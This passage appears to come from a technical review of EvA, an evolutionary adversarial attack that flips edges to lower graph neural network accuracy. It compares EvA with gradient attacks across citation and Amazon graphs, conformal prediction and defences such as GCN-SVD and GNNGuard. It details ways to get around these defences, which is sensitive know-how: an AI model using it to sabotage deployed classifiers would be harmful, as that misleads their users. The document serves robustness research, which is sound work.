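That failure doesn't show that evolutionary search itself is weak. In *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI*, a survey of evolutionary attacks and defences, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that results also depend on how an attack represents its candidates and defines fitness, how informative the model's feedback is, and how many queries the attack can make. Studies often change several of these at once, so it is hard to tell how much evolution contributes. Dong and colleagues call for more controlled comparisons with other black-box searches.

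Akhondzadeh and colleagues attribute the 2018 algorithm's weakness largely to its loss function and its mutations. Cross-entropy's bias towards misclassified nodes did little harm in the original test, where each attack had a single target, but it matters in a global attack. Random mutations also become less useful when the attacker can choose any pair of nodes. With 281 targets on Cora-ML, only 19% of all pairs include a target, so about 14 of 75 random flips would directly change a target's links.

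## How does a modern evolutionary attack work?

EvA, which Akhondzadeh and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2026, uses the same cycle of selection, crossover and mutation as the 2018 genetic algorithm. It differs most importantly in how it scores candidates, but also in where it makes random changes and how it stores each attack.

### Attacks as short lists

EvA stores each candidate as a list of numbers, and each number stands for a pair of nodes to flip. On Cora-ML, 0 stands for papers 0 and 1, 1 stands for papers 0 and 2, and so on up to 3,946,644. The list has as many entries as the budget has flips, so no candidate can exceed the budget, even after crossover. If a number occurs twice, the attack flips that pair once and the other entry has no effect.

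The lists also save memory. For a population of 1,024 candidates, storing a yes or no for every pair of Cora-ML papers would take 4 billion entries, while the lists contain 76,800 numbers in total at a budget of 75 flips. On ogbn-arxiv, the 2018 algorithm ran out of memory at every budget until Akhondzadeh and colleagues changed it to use the same kind of list.

The first population is random, except that every flip must have at least one end among the target nodes.

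### One generation

Each round of the search has five steps:

1. Apply each list to the clean graph, run the model, and record its accuracy on the targets. The attacker wants this to be low.
2. Keep the best candidates for the next population.
3. Hold a tournament to choose each parent: draw two candidates at random and take the one with the lower accuracy.
4. Cut the lists of two parents at the same random positions, and build a new list by taking pieces from each parent in turn.
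5. Give each entry of the new list a 1% chance of changing to a new random pair.

Suppose an attacker has five flips and five target papers, a to e, which the model classifies correctly. Papers w, x, y and z belong to a rival subject. One link to a rival paper is enough to make the model misclassify a, b or c, but d and e each take two. Links between targets have no effect. The table follows two parents through crossover, with a single cut after the third flip, and then mutation:

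| Candidate | Flips | Misclassified | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent 1 | a–w, d–x, d–y, a–x, d–z | a, d | 60% |
| Parent 2 | e–w, a–y, a–z, b–z, b–w | a, b | 60% |
| After crossover | a–w, d–x, d–y, b–z, b–w | a, b, d | 40% |
| After mutation | a–w, d–x, d–y, b–z, c–x | a, b, c, d | 20% |

Each parent wastes flips on papers that the model already misclassifies. Crossover happens to join the useful part of one list to the useful part of the other, and mutation replaces a flip that b didn't need. No attack with five flips can do better here. Most children do worse. For example, combining the start of parent 2 with the end of parent 1 would give e–w, a–y, a–z, a–x and d–z, which makes the model misclassify only a. That candidate would probably lose its tournaments and drop out of the population.

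In most experiments, Akhondzadeh and colleagues use a population of 1,024 candidates, 500 rounds and 30 cuts per crossover, which requires about 512,000 runs of the model on altered graphs. Choosing each parent by a tournament between two candidates favours good attacks only mildly. The best candidate becomes a parent about twice as often as an average one, so weaker candidates have time to contribute useful flips.

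Thirty cuts split a list of 75 flips into 31 pieces of two or three flips each, so a child is close to a random mixture of its parents. Mixing the flips this way is reasonable because their order does not affect the graph, but it can separate two flips that only work together. If only one parent has both flips, and they are far apart in the list, about a quarter of its children inherit both.

At a mutation rate of 1%, a list of 75 flips changes in 0.75 places on average, and 47% of children have no mutation. Akhondzadeh and colleagues found that higher rates made the attack weaker because they upset the balance between trying new flips and keeping good ones.

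Over a run with 75 flips, the starting population and the mutations together propose about 460,000 pairs. Cora-ML has 749,989 pairs that include one of the 281 targets, so the search never tries many of them. It can only succeed if many different flips are about equally useful. Only one in 500 of these pairs is an existing edge, so EvA rarely proposes removing an edge and mainly adds them.

### Why accuracy works as a fitness

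A gradient attack can't optimize accuracy directly because accuracy changes only in jumps. A tournament only compares two candidates, so the jumps don't matter. Two lists of 75 flips often differ by a few misclassified papers, which is enough to rank them. The attacker needs only the predicted and true labels, not confidence scores.

Accuracy is still a coarse measure. With 281 targets it can take only 282 values, so many of the 1,024 candidates tie. It also doesn't reflect partial progress. In the example, adding the link e–w brings paper e closer to being misclassified, but the list containing that flip scores no better than if the flip were useless. The flip can survive only by chance until the list gains a second link to a rival.

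Akhondzadeh and colleagues tested three fitness measures in EvA. Cross-entropy wasted much of the budget on papers that the model already misclassified, as it does in gradient attacks. A margin-based loss did much better, and accuracy was slightly better still. Accuracy may have done better because a margin loss also rewards progress on papers that never cross the decision boundary. Since the margin loss came close, avoiding cross-entropy seems to matter more than using accuracy.

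Accuracy doesn't work as a fitness function for attacks on a single target, because it is 100% for every failed attack and 0% for every successful one. With no way to rank failed candidates, the genetic algorithm is no better than random search. EvA therefore uses the tanh-margin loss for these attacks. If one candidate leaves the target with a margin of 2.0 and another with 0.4, both have failed, but their losses are −0.96 and −0.38, so the second wins the tournament.

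The tanh doesn't change which candidates win a tournament here, because it preserves the order of the margins and a tournament depends only on that order. It matters when the loss sums over many nodes. In either case, the attacker now needs the model's scores as well as its labels.

### Mutations near the targets

EvA requires every new flip to include a target, because most random flips don't. Akhondzadeh and colleagues call this targeted mutation. They also point out that a defender who remembers the training graph could easily undo flips between two training papers.

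The rule excludes some flips that could work, such as a new link between a target's neighbour and a rival paper. Excluding them probably makes the attack only slightly weaker, because in tests of Nettack, changing the target's own links did far more damage than changing only the links of nearby nodes.

Adaptive targeted mutation also ignores targets that the model already misclassifies. In the example, only c and e are still classified correctly after crossover. The next mutation must include one of them, and the other end can be any of the remaining eight papers. Only a link between c and a rival paper helps, and the chance of drawing one is 1/2 × 4/8, or 25%. If the mutation could choose any of the 36 pairs, the chance would be 11%.

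The attack can still link another node to a target that is already misclassified, since that target may help mislead its new neighbour. Links between two targets can be especially efficient because one flip may cause two errors. With a 5% budget on Cora-ML, EvA lowered a GCN's accuracy from 81.1% to 53.0%. For 281 targets, that is about 79 additional errors from roughly 75 flips, or slightly more than one error per flip.

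### Which changes made the difference

Akhondzadeh and colleagues measured the effects of the new fitness and the new mutation by adding them to their version of the 2018 algorithm, separately and together. The table gives the accuracy of a GCN on Cora-ML after each attack:

| Attack | 1% budget | 2% | 5% | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 algorithm | 80.71% | 80.28% | 78.86% | 76.86% | 75.08% |
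| With adaptive targeted mutation | 78.50% | 76.65% | 72.52% | 68.75% | 65.33% |
| With accuracy as fitness | 75.08% | 69.39% | 54.02% | 48.32% | 44.41% |
| EvA, with both | 74.80% | 68.96% | 52.95% | 41.99% | 37.65% |

At a 10% budget, the better mutation lowers accuracy by 8 points, the better fitness function by almost 29, and the two together by 35. A genetic algorithm with the wrong fitness function is therefore a weak attack even with a large budget. Changing the loss also doubled the damage of the greedy gradient attack that Geisler and colleagues tested, so a poor objective can weaken both search-based and gradient-based attacks.

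With accuracy as the fitness function, adaptive targeted mutation adds only 0.3 points at a 1% budget but more than 6 points at 10%. This is probably because larger attacks leave fewer targets that the model still classifies correctly. At 10%, the model misclassifies more than half the targets by the end of the search, so a mutation that picks targets without checking their classification will often pick a paper that needs no further changes.

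The paper gives inconsistent figures for the 2018 algorithm. At a 10% budget, the earlier table gives 76.86%, but a later table comparing EvA with "Dai et al." gives 68.75%. At every budget the two tables share, the later "Dai et al." figures match the earlier table's row for adaptive targeted mutation to within 0.01 points. The label may be wrong, or the later comparison may have used a version with the improved mutation. EvA therefore has a large lead over the 2018 algorithm at the 10% budget, of either 35 or 27 points.

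Akhondzadeh and colleagues didn't remove crossover in their ablation, so it is unclear how much recombining attacks helps compared with only mutating the best ones. They also didn't include a random search with the same number of model runs.

### Many graphs in one run

A genetic algorithm has to run the model on every candidate, but it can evaluate many at once. EvA places the altered graphs side by side and treats them as one large graph. Since no edges connect the copies, no information passes between them, and every node gets the same prediction as in a separate run. For Cora-ML, 1,024 copies make a graph of 2.9 million nodes and about 8.2 million edges, which fits on one GPU. On PubMed, Akhondzadeh and colleagues evaluate fewer candidates at a time.

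Larger populations start with more varied flips. In tests on PubMed with populations from 32 to 4,096, the attack became stronger as the population grew. Running more rounds also strengthened it, but by less. Adaptive targeted mutation improved the attack at every population size.

### Dividing the targets on large graphs

On ogbn-arxiv, the lists become very long. Akhondzadeh and colleagues attack about 49,000 of its papers. If these were a random sample, a 10% budget would allow about 58,000 flips. A mutation rate of 1% would then change about 580 flips in every child. One accuracy figure would measure their combined effect, so a few good changes could easily go unnoticed among hundreds of bad ones.

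EvA addresses this with divide and conquer. It splits the targets into 98 groups of about 500 and attacks one group at a time, with a share of the budget that depends on how many edges touch the group. Each attack starts from the graph altered by the previous one. After the last group, the attacker runs the model once more on the final graph, since later flips may have undone some of the earlier damage.

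Each search now has only about 690 flips to choose, and a mutation changes about seven of them. The number of possible lists also shrinks enormously. If M is the number of node pairs and the attacker divides a budget δ into δ₁ and δ₂, the search no longer covers M^δ lists but

M^δ₁ + M^δ₂

For ten flips on Cora-ML, splitting the budget in half reduces the number of possible lists from about 10⁶⁶ to about 2 × 10³³. But EvA then can't revise the flips it chose for an early group, even if different flips would help with a later one.

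The next table shows a GCN's accuracy on ogbn-arxiv, which was 70.5% before the attack. The 2018 algorithm uses EvA's lists here because it would otherwise run out of memory.

| Attack | 1% budget | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 algorithm | 69.79% | 69.56% | 68.81% | 67.77% |
| EvA without division | 66.86% | 66.80% | 65.18% | 63.51% |
| EvA with division | 61.08% | 56.31% | 51.60% | 47.56% |

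Doubling the budget from 1% to 2% lowers accuracy by another 0.06 points if the attack doesn't divide the targets, and by almost 5 points if it does. Without division, the attack has thousands more flips but can't find good uses for them. At a 10% budget, dividing the targets more than triples the loss of accuracy, from 7 to 23 points.

Part of this gain may come from extra computation. EvA runs the model 13,500 times for each group (45 candidates over 300 rounds), or about 1.3 million times for all 98 groups. Akhondzadeh and colleagues don't give separate settings for the undivided attack. If it used the same settings, it ran the model only about 1% as many times.

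The division may also loosen the budget. The paper sets each group's share at ε times the number of edges that touch the group, so an edge between two groups counts toward both shares. With 49,000 random targets, the shares would add up to about 17% more flips than the overall limit, unless the code corrects for this. These extra flips couldn't explain the gain, because the divided attack does more damage with a 1% budget than the undivided one does with a 10% budget.

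Dividing the targets didn't help on Cora-ML because the search can already handle the whole problem there. The technique doesn't require an evolutionary search, and it also improves PRBCD on ogbn-arxiv.

### Keeping within local budgets

The length of the list enforces the global budget, but not a limit on each node. To respect local budgets, EvA has to remove flips from any candidate that adds too many links to the same node. It ranks the flips by how common they are in the current population. The score of a flip e is

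s(e) = (number of candidates that contain e) / (population size) + u

where u is a random number between 0 and 0.05 that breaks ties. A flip found in 300 of 1,024 candidates scores between 0.29 and 0.34. Suppose a paper with four links may gain two, but a candidate gives it three. EvA keeps the two highest-scoring flips and drops the third.

Popularity is a reasonable guide because good attacks have more children, so useful flips spread. But a useless flip can also spread if it is in a list with many useful ones. Popularity is also of little use at the start, when almost every flip is unique. So on PubMed, EvA removes flips at random for the first 50 rounds, with a higher chance of removing those whose ends are furthest over their limits.

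Random removal worked well enough for the whole search on Cora-ML and Citeseer. On PubMed, so many flips broke a limit that removing and replacing them added too much noise. Akhondzadeh and colleagues attribute this to PubMed being larger and denser than the other graphs, but it has fewer links per node than Cora-ML, so its size is the more likely reason.

### Attacking a statistical guarantee

A search can optimize any objective that the attacker can compute, even one without a useful gradient. Akhondzadeh and colleagues use this to attack robustness certificates and conformal prediction, a method that outputs a set of possible labels instead of a single one. The set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α, where the user chooses α. With α = 0.1, the guarantee is 90%. A set with several labels indicates that the model is uncertain.

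Bojchevski (2026), in *Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks*, describes how to build these sets:

1. Choose a score s(x, y) for how well label y fits node x, such as the model's probability for that label.
2. Take some labelled nodes that the model didn't train on, called the calibration set. Compute the scores of their true labels, and choose a threshold q that all but a fraction α of them reach.
3. For a new node, output every label that reaches the threshold: C(x) = { y : s(x, y) ≥ q }.

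With 999 calibration papers and α = 0.1, q is the 100th lowest score. The score of a new paper's true label is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so it falls below q 10% of the time. Suppose q is 0.2 and the model gives a paper probabilities of 0.55, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05 for four subjects. The set contains the first two. If the second is correct, the model's top prediction is wrong but the set still includes the right answer.

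The guarantee depends on the calibration nodes and the new nodes being exchangeable, which means that their order carries no information. It holds for any score, however poor the model is, but a poor model needs larger sets. *Enhancing Trustworthiness of Graph Neural Networks with Rank-Based Conformal Training* (2025) therefore evaluates these methods by two measures. Coverage is the share of test nodes whose set contains the true label:

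Coverage = (1/|T|) Σ_{i ∈ T} 1[ yᵢ ∈ C(xᵢ) ]

The other measure, inefficiency, is the size of the prediction sets. A set with all seven subjects in Cora-ML always contains the right one but is useless.

An attacker can break the coverage guarantee of conformal prediction by pushing true labels out of their prediction sets. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) distinguishes attacks that alter the test inputs from those that alter the calibration set. On a graph, the same edge flip can do both, because calibration and test nodes may be neighbours. A flip that lowers a target's score may also lower the scores of calibration nodes, which moves the threshold. Coverage changes in discrete steps, so a gradient attack would need a smooth substitute for the whole procedure. EvA only has to score its candidates by coverage instead of accuracy.

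Akhondzadeh and colleagues tested this on Cora-ML. They set aside 10% of the papers as targets and 60% as unlabelled papers, and the defender calibrated on a random part of the unlabelled papers. The attacker didn't know which part, so it calibrated on all of the unlabelled papers during the search. A flip set that lowers coverage with all of them should have a similar effect with a random part of them.

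Coverage of an ordinary GCN fell quickly as the budget grew, and the attack broke the guarantee. Coverage fell more slowly for a GCN trained on attacked graphs. In a separate attack, EvA maximised the average set size, and both models' sets grew. Akhondzadeh and colleagues plot these results without giving exact figures.

Recalibrating the threshold doesn't restore the guarantee after an attack, because the attacker picks flips that harm the targets more than the calibration nodes, so the two groups no longer behave alike. Bojchevski explains that new nodes and edges can also make the old threshold invalid when a graph grows naturally, but in that case recalibrating can restore the guarantee.

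The experiment assumes that the attacker knows the true labels of the targets and of about 1,700 calibration candidates, which are needed to compute coverage but were never used to train the model. It also doesn't compare EvA with a gradient attack on coverage. An attacker could probably build one, for example by applying tanh to the gap between the threshold and each true label's score. Foth et al. and Heijmans et al. needed similar hand-made substitutes for their models. EvA's advantage here is that it needs almost no extra design work, but it may not find the strongest attack.

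Defenders can make the sets more robust by averaging each score over random changes to the input and allowing for the worst change within a stated limit. According to Bojchevski, one recent method needs about 150 noisy samples per input, and another needs just one.

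## Which kind of attack lowers accuracy more at the same budget?

EvA lowers accuracy more than PRBCD in nearly every published test that gives both the same budget. Its lead is small when the budget is only a few flips, and often shrinks again when the budget reaches a thousand or more. Akhondzadeh and colleagues, who designed EvA, ran almost all of these tests.

In their main test, they attack a GCN on Cora-ML in the inductive setting, where its accuracy on the clean graph is 81.07%. The table shows averages over five random splits of the dataset's papers. Its flip counts assume 281 random targets, and the last two columns divide the additional errors by the number of flips.

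| Budget | Flips | Accuracy after PRBCD | Accuracy after EvA | Errors per flip, PRBCD | Errors per flip, EvA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15 | 76.44% | 74.80% | 0.87 | 1.17 |
| 2% | 30 | 73.17% | 68.97% | 0.74 | 1.13 |
| 5% | 75 | 66.48% | 52.95% | 0.55 | 1.05 |
| 10% | 151 | 58.51% | 41.99% | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| 15% | 227 | 52.67% | 37.65% | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| 20% | 303 | 47.19% | 35.37% | 0.31 | 0.42 |

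EvA lowers accuracy about as much with a 5% budget as PRBCD does with 15%. At 1%, EvA's lead of 1.6 percentage points is no larger than the typical variation between splits. From 5% upwards, its lead is several times larger than that variation.

EvA causes slightly more than one error per flip until the budget passes 5%. PRBCD causes less than one error per flip even with 15 flips, and its efficiency falls from the start. EvA's returns also diminish beyond 10%. Doubling the budget from 10% to 20% lowers accuracy by another 6.6 points with EvA and 11.3 points with PRBCD. The drop is smaller with EvA partly because it has already succeeded on the easier targets.

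PRBCD's random blocks don't seem to be what limits its effectiveness. PGD, which works on all node pairs at once, left accuracy at 59.1% with a 10% budget, within a percentage point of the accuracy under PRBCD, according to an online summary of the ICLR version of Akhondzadeh and colleagues' paper.

### Other models and graphs

Akhondzadeh and colleagues repeated the test on two other citation graphs and with three other models: GAT, GPRGNN and APPNP. APPNP first makes a prediction from each node's own features and then spreads these predictions through the graph with fixed weights. Each cell gives the accuracy after PRBCD, then after EvA:

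| Graph | Budget | GCN | GAT | APPNP | GPRGNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 5% | 66.5 / 53.0 | 58.6 / 41.0 | 68.8 / 56.5 | 64.8 / 51.5 |
| Cora-ML | 20% | 47.2 / 35.4 | 36.9 / 8.1 | 50.0 / 41.4 | 48.7 / 34.5 |
| PubMed | 5% | 64.2 / 56.2 | 59.7 / 52.2 | 65.1 / 57.1 | 64.5 / 56.0 |
| PubMed | 20% | 43.9 / 39.1 | 35.9 / 24.2 | 45.8 / 41.9 | 45.8 / 42.4 |
| Citeseer | 5% | 81.0 / 72.7 | 76.6 / 67.1 | 81.8 / 74.3 | 82.0 / 73.5 |
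| Citeseer | 20% | 67.6 / 44.3 | 63.2 / 27.6 | 69.3 / 54.8 | 69.6 / 50.1 |

With six budgets, three graphs and four models, there are 72 comparisons, and EvA is stronger in all of them. Its average lead is 10.4 points, close to the figure of about 11 that Akhondzadeh and colleagues give in their abstract. But the average hides a strong dependence on the budget:

| Budget | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
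|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvA's average lead (points) | 2.1 | 4.0 | 10.2 | 15.4 | 15.4 | 15.0 |

The choice between the two attacks makes little difference at the smallest budgets, which are also the most realistic. On Citeseer with a 1% budget, for example, EvA lowers a GCN's accuracy by less than one percentage point more than PRBCD does. A small gap would be expected here if interactions between flips cause much of PRBCD's disadvantage, because a few flips spread over hundreds of targets rarely interact. It would also be expected if PRBCD simply divided large budgets badly among the targets.

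The two kinds of attack differ most on GAT. At a 20% budget on Cora-ML, EvA reduces GAT's accuracy to 8.1%, below the 14% expected from random guessing among seven subjects. PRBCD had already looked unreliable on this model. When Gosch and colleagues attacked a GAT on Citeseer, LRBCD did more damage than PRBCD, even though LRBCD had to respect extra limits. EvA's lead on GAT may therefore come more from a weak gradient attack than from an unusually good search.

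Akhondzadeh and colleagues probably attacked a smaller version of Citeseer than the one they describe, so their results on it are hard to compare with those of other papers. Every accuracy they report for it is a multiple of 1/840, which fits five splits with 168 targets each, but a tenth of the 3,312 nodes they list would be 331. The difference in size wouldn't affect the comparison between the attacks, since they ran both on the same version.

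How the researchers chose the training papers also made little difference to EvA's lead. When they trained a GCN on equal numbers of Cora-ML papers from each subject, the lead at a 5% budget was again 13.5 points.

### Where the lead shrinks or reverses

On the two Amazon graphs, EvA's lead is much smaller:

| Graph | Attack | 1% budget | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon-Photo | PRBCD | 84.3% | 81.1% | 75.9% | 71.6% |
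| Amazon-Photo | EvA | 80.4% | 78.0% | 72.7% | 67.0% |
| Amazon-Computers | PRBCD | 77.3% | 73.6% | 66.9% | 62.0% |
| Amazon-Computers | EvA | 72.9% | 70.1% | 65.7% | 60.1% |

On Amazon-Computers, EvA's lead is 4.3 points at a 1% budget, 1.2 points at 5% and 1.9 points at 10%. EvA's results vary by about three to four points between runs at the two larger budgets, so its leads there could be due to chance.

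On ogbn-arxiv, the order reverses. PRBCD and EvA start from a GCN with 70.53% accuracy:

| Budget | PRBCD | EvA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 69.83% | 69.21% |
| 0.5% | 68.64% | 67.59% |
| 1% | 66.27% | 66.86% |

The 1% figure for EvA comes from a search over all the targets at once. With divide and conquer, EvA reaches 61.08% and is ahead again, but a fair comparison on this graph must also use divide and conquer with PRBCD.

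EvA's lead over PRBCD also shrinks as the budget grows in the ogbn-arxiv test with 1,000 controlled nodes. With a 1% budget, accuracy on the 1,500 targets was 59.3% under EvA and 64.9% under PRBCD, a gap of 5.6 points. With a 5% budget, it was 53.9% under EvA and 54.7% under PRBCD, a gap of 0.8 points. If the targets have the average number of links, these budgets are about 200 and 1,000 flips.

Long lists of flips are probably the main cause, because EvA gives a whole list one score, while PRBCD uses the gradient to score each flip in its block separately. On PubMed, EvA's lead on a GCN also falls, from 12.6 points with about 840 flips to 4.8 with about 1,680. But the number of flips can't be the only factor, because on Amazon-Photo the lead is largest at the largest budget.

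### With a limit on each node

LRBCD is the natural rival when the attacker must also respect local budgets, here 50% of each node's links. These are a GCN's accuracies after each attack:

| Graph | Attack | 1% budget | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | LRBCD | 78.5% | 71.1% | 64.4% | 57.4% |
| Cora-ML | EvA | 75.1% | 60.2% | 56.1% | 52.9% |
| Citeseer | LRBCD | 88.5% | 83.7% | 80.1% | 75.4% |
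| Citeseer | EvA | 87.4% | 78.2% | 76.4% | 74.5% |
| PubMed | LRBCD | 74.9% | 65.7% | 60.2% | 54.1% |
| PubMed | EvA | 74.1% | 63.4% | 61.5% | 60.5% |

On Cora-ML, EvA's lead is largest at a 5% budget, at 10.9 points. At that budget, EvA lowers accuracy to 60.2% even with local limits, while PRBCD lowers it to only 66.5% without them.

On PubMed, LRBCD lowers the GCN's accuracy more than EvA does at budgets of 10% and above, contrary to the claim by Akhondzadeh and colleagues that EvA is "consistently better than LRBCD". At a 20% budget, the difference is 6.5 points on the GCN and 5.6 points on GPRGNN.

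On PubMed, raising the budget from 5% to 20% adds about 1,260 flips, but EvA lowers the GCN's accuracy by only 2.9 more points, compared with 11.6 more for LRBCD. When a node reaches its limit, LRBCD can move to the next-best flip in its ranking, while EvA has to find a replacement by proposing flips at random.

This result is also direct evidence that EvA can miss a much better attack. If both runs applied the same limits, EvA could have chosen the same set of flips as LRBCD, but its search didn't find that set or any other as good.

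### One target at a time

In the targeted test, PRBCD beats EvA only when the budget is a single flip. On Cora-ML, with the maximum budget of ten flips, PRBCD fails on 16 nodes and EvA fails on two.

EvA may lose to PRBCD at one flip because it draws candidates at random and can miss the best one. A target in Cora-ML has 2,809 possible flips that include it, one for each other paper, so an attacker could try them all. If EvA used its standard settings, its starting population would contain 1,024 draws. Crossover can't create anything new from lists with a single entry, and mutation changes only 1% of them, which adds about ten draws per round. Over 500 rounds, EvA would make roughly 6,100 draws, with many repeats, and cover about 89% of the options. It would then miss the best flip about one time in nine. EvA also ignores flips that don't include the target, which PRBCD can use. The one-flip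 result therefore doesn't prove that the gradient ranks single flips well.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues say EvA's advantage at larger budgets is expected, because a greedy approach can find the optimal attack when the budget is at most two flips. This is true for a budget of one if the attacker tests every flip exactly. But the interacting pairs they found on Cora-ML contradict it for a budget of two, because a greedy attacker would never start with a flip that makes the attack worse, even if a second flip would make it succeed.

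Greedy choice can fail even when every flip helps on its own. Suppose the target's margin is 1.0 and the attacker has two flips to push it below zero:

| Flips made | Margin |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0 |
| a | 0.5 |
| b | 0.8 |
| c | 0.8 |
| a and b | 0.3 |
| a and c | 0.3 |
| b and c | −0.2 |

A greedy attacker flips a first because it is the best single flip, and then can't get below 0.3. The only successful attack combines b and c. A ReLU unit can produce this interaction because it stays off if each new link alone leaves its input below zero, but both links together may switch it on.

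How often this matters in practice is unknown. An attacker could find out for a given target by testing all 3.9 million pairs of flips that include the target, which would take about eight times as many model runs as a standard EvA attack.

A greedy search is still a strong targeted attack. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* tested one on Cora-ML and Citeseer with 120 targets per data split, chosen to cover a range of degrees. At each step, the attack runs the model on every possible flip that touches the target or one of its neighbours and makes the most damaging one. PGD and Nettack rarely beat it, although several attacks often tied. For a Cora-ML paper with four links, each step takes about 12,000 model runs, which is practical for one target but not for choosing 75 flips that affect hundreds of targets. EvA's targeted test would be more informative if it included this greedy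 search as a second baseline.

### Which nodes the attacks choose

Akhondzadeh and colleagues ran each of the two attacks ten times with a 10% budget to compare which links they flipped. Both made most of their flips on nodes with few links, where a GCN gives a new link the most weight.

*Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* reports the same pattern for the strongest global attacks on a GCN. The nodes at the ends of the altered edges averaged 2.0 links, in a version of Cora-ML where the overall average is 4.1. About 0.1% of the flips removed an edge, compared with 2% in targeted attacks.

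EvA spread its flips more widely than PRBCD in three respects:

| Property | Both attacks | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Degree | mostly nodes with few links | EvA used more flips on well-connected nodes |
| Margin on the clean graph | – | EvA used more flips on nodes with high margins |
| Class | one class received the most flips | EvA spread its flips more evenly over the classes |

EvA also exceeded the 50% local limit less often than PRBCD when neither attack had to respect it. PRBCD therefore concentrates more of its changes on the same nodes, some of which the model may already misclassify.

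The difference in margins could come from the tanh-margin loss, whose gradient is small for confidently classified nodes and so does little to steer PRBCD toward attacking them. EvA's fitness doesn't reward partial progress on these nodes either, but its search can find by chance a combination of flips that changes a node's prediction, and selection can then keep that combination.

The pattern could also arise because EvA causes more errors and so has to move on to harder targets. At a 10% budget on Cora-ML, EvA leaves about 118 of the 281 targets correctly classified, while PRBCD leaves about 164. Comparing the attacks at budgets where they cause the same number of errors, such as 5% for EvA and 15% for PRBCD, could separate the two explanations.

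### Adversarially trained models

Akhondzadeh and colleagues also used adversarial training on a GCN and a GPRGNN, with each of three attacks and a budget of 20%. They then attacked the finished models on Cora-ML. These are the results at a 10% budget:

| Model | Attack used in training | Accuracy after PRBCD | Accuracy after EvA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | none | 58.5% | 42.0% |
| GCN | LRBCD | 62.4% | 48.4% |
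| GCN | PRBCD | 64.1% | 49.1% |
| GCN | EvA | 64.3% | 50.0% |
| GPRGNN | none | 57.9% | 42.2% |
| GPRGNN | LRBCD | 66.9% | 56.6% |
| GPRGNN | PRBCD | 65.1% | 56.9% |
| GPRGNN | EvA | 64.9% | 54.7% |

EvA remains stronger in every case. On the GCN, training hardly reduces its lead over PRBCD. On GPRGNN, the lead falls from 15.7 points to between 8 and 10. With a 20% budget and training against PRBCD, the lead is only 3.8 points, which is within the variation between splits.

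Training against the stronger attack doesn't reliably produce a more robust model. Akhondzadeh and colleagues write that training with EvA made models slightly more robust. GCN models trained with EvA did slightly better against both attacks than those trained with PRBCD, but GPRGNN models trained with EvA did slightly worse. EvA may be more useful for testing a model than for training one.

Adversarial training changes a model's weights but not its structure, so PRBCD can calculate gradients through the trained model in these tests without special preparation.

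### Models with a built-in defence

Other defences change the model itself, for example by filtering out suspicious edges. An attack that isn't designed around the filter may waste flips on edges that the filter removes. A defence can also block the gradient without making the model safer. A fair test therefore needs an adaptive attack, which is designed for the specific defence.

*Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* surveyed 49 defences and found that researchers had almost never tested them with adaptive attacks, which are designed against the defended model itself. Most had instead computed an attack on an ordinary GCN and applied the same perturbations to the defended model. The paper's adaptive attacks on seven popular defences lowered their measured robustness by about 40% on average. Almost half of the seven were less robust than an ordinary GCN.

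The next table shows how much adaptation matters for evasion attacks on Cora-ML. The score summarises accuracy over a range of budgets. It is 0 for a model no better than one that ignores the edges, and 1 for a model that is always perfectly accurate.

| Model | Flips chosen for an ordinary GCN | Flips chosen for the model itself |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GCN | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| SVD-GCN | 0.28 | 0.02 |
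| GNNGuard | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| RGCN | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Soft-Median | 0.40 | 0.29 |

SVD-GCN, also called GCN-SVD, replaces the adjacency matrix with a low-rank approximation. This keeps the graph's broad structure, described by its 50 most important eigenvectors, and discards the fine detail. A new link between two obscure papers is usually fine detail, so it largely disappears. An attacker can calculate gradients through the approximation, but they are very unstable.

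The adaptive attack avoids these gradients by estimating how much of each change survives. If LRA is the low-rank approximation and δA contains the attacker's changes, it uses

LRA(A + δA) ≈ LRA(A) + δA ∘ W, with Wᵢⱼ = ½ (Pᵢᵢ + Pⱼⱼ)

Here ∘ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. P = Σₖ vₖvₖᵀ sums over the eigenvectors vₖ that the defence keeps, and Pᵢᵢ is the share of a change at node i that survives, from 0 to 1. A new link between two well-connected papers with Pᵢᵢ values of 0.9 and 0.7 has a weight of 0.8, while a link between two obscure papers with values of 0.02 and 0.04 has a weight of 0.03. The attack therefore favours damaging links that the defence will keep. The nodes it chose had about 20 links on average, ten times the average in the attacks on an ordinary GCN.

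GNNGuard compares the model's internal representations of linked nodes and ignores links whose similarity is below 0.1. This cutoff can give a useful candidate link a gradient of zero, so the adaptive attack keeps the cutoff from blocking the gradient. The attack also enlarges a small constant in the formula to prevent numerical errors. These changes apply only during the attack, and the final accuracy is measured on the original defence.

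The other two models take less work to attack. RGCN represents each node by a probability distribution and gives uncertain features less weight, and an ordinary gradient attack works well on it. Soft-Median replaces the average over neighbours with a smooth version of the median, so an unusual neighbour has less influence. An attacker can calculate gradients through it, but a stronger version of the attack also changes how the model compares a node with papers it isn't yet linked to.

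Akhondzadeh and colleagues compared EvA and PRBCD on all four. The online summary of their ICLR paper gives these accuracies on Cora-ML as whole percentages. Its figures for the undefended GCN match those in the earlier preprint.

| Model | PRBCD, 5% budget | EvA, 5% | PRBCD, 10% | EvA, 10% | EvA's lead at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN-SVD | 73% | 54% | 70% | 41% | 29 points |
| GNNGuard | 70% | 55% | 66% | 45% | 21 points |
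| Robust-GCN (RGCN) | 68% | 59% | 63% | 52% | 11 points |
| Soft-Median | 73% | 69% | 68% | 62% | 6 points |

EvA's lead over PRBCD is largest on the two defences that most disrupt an ordinary gradient attack. On the other two defences, its lead is smaller than the 16.5 points on an undefended GCN. The two large leads may therefore come partly from using PRBCD without properly adapting it to those defences.

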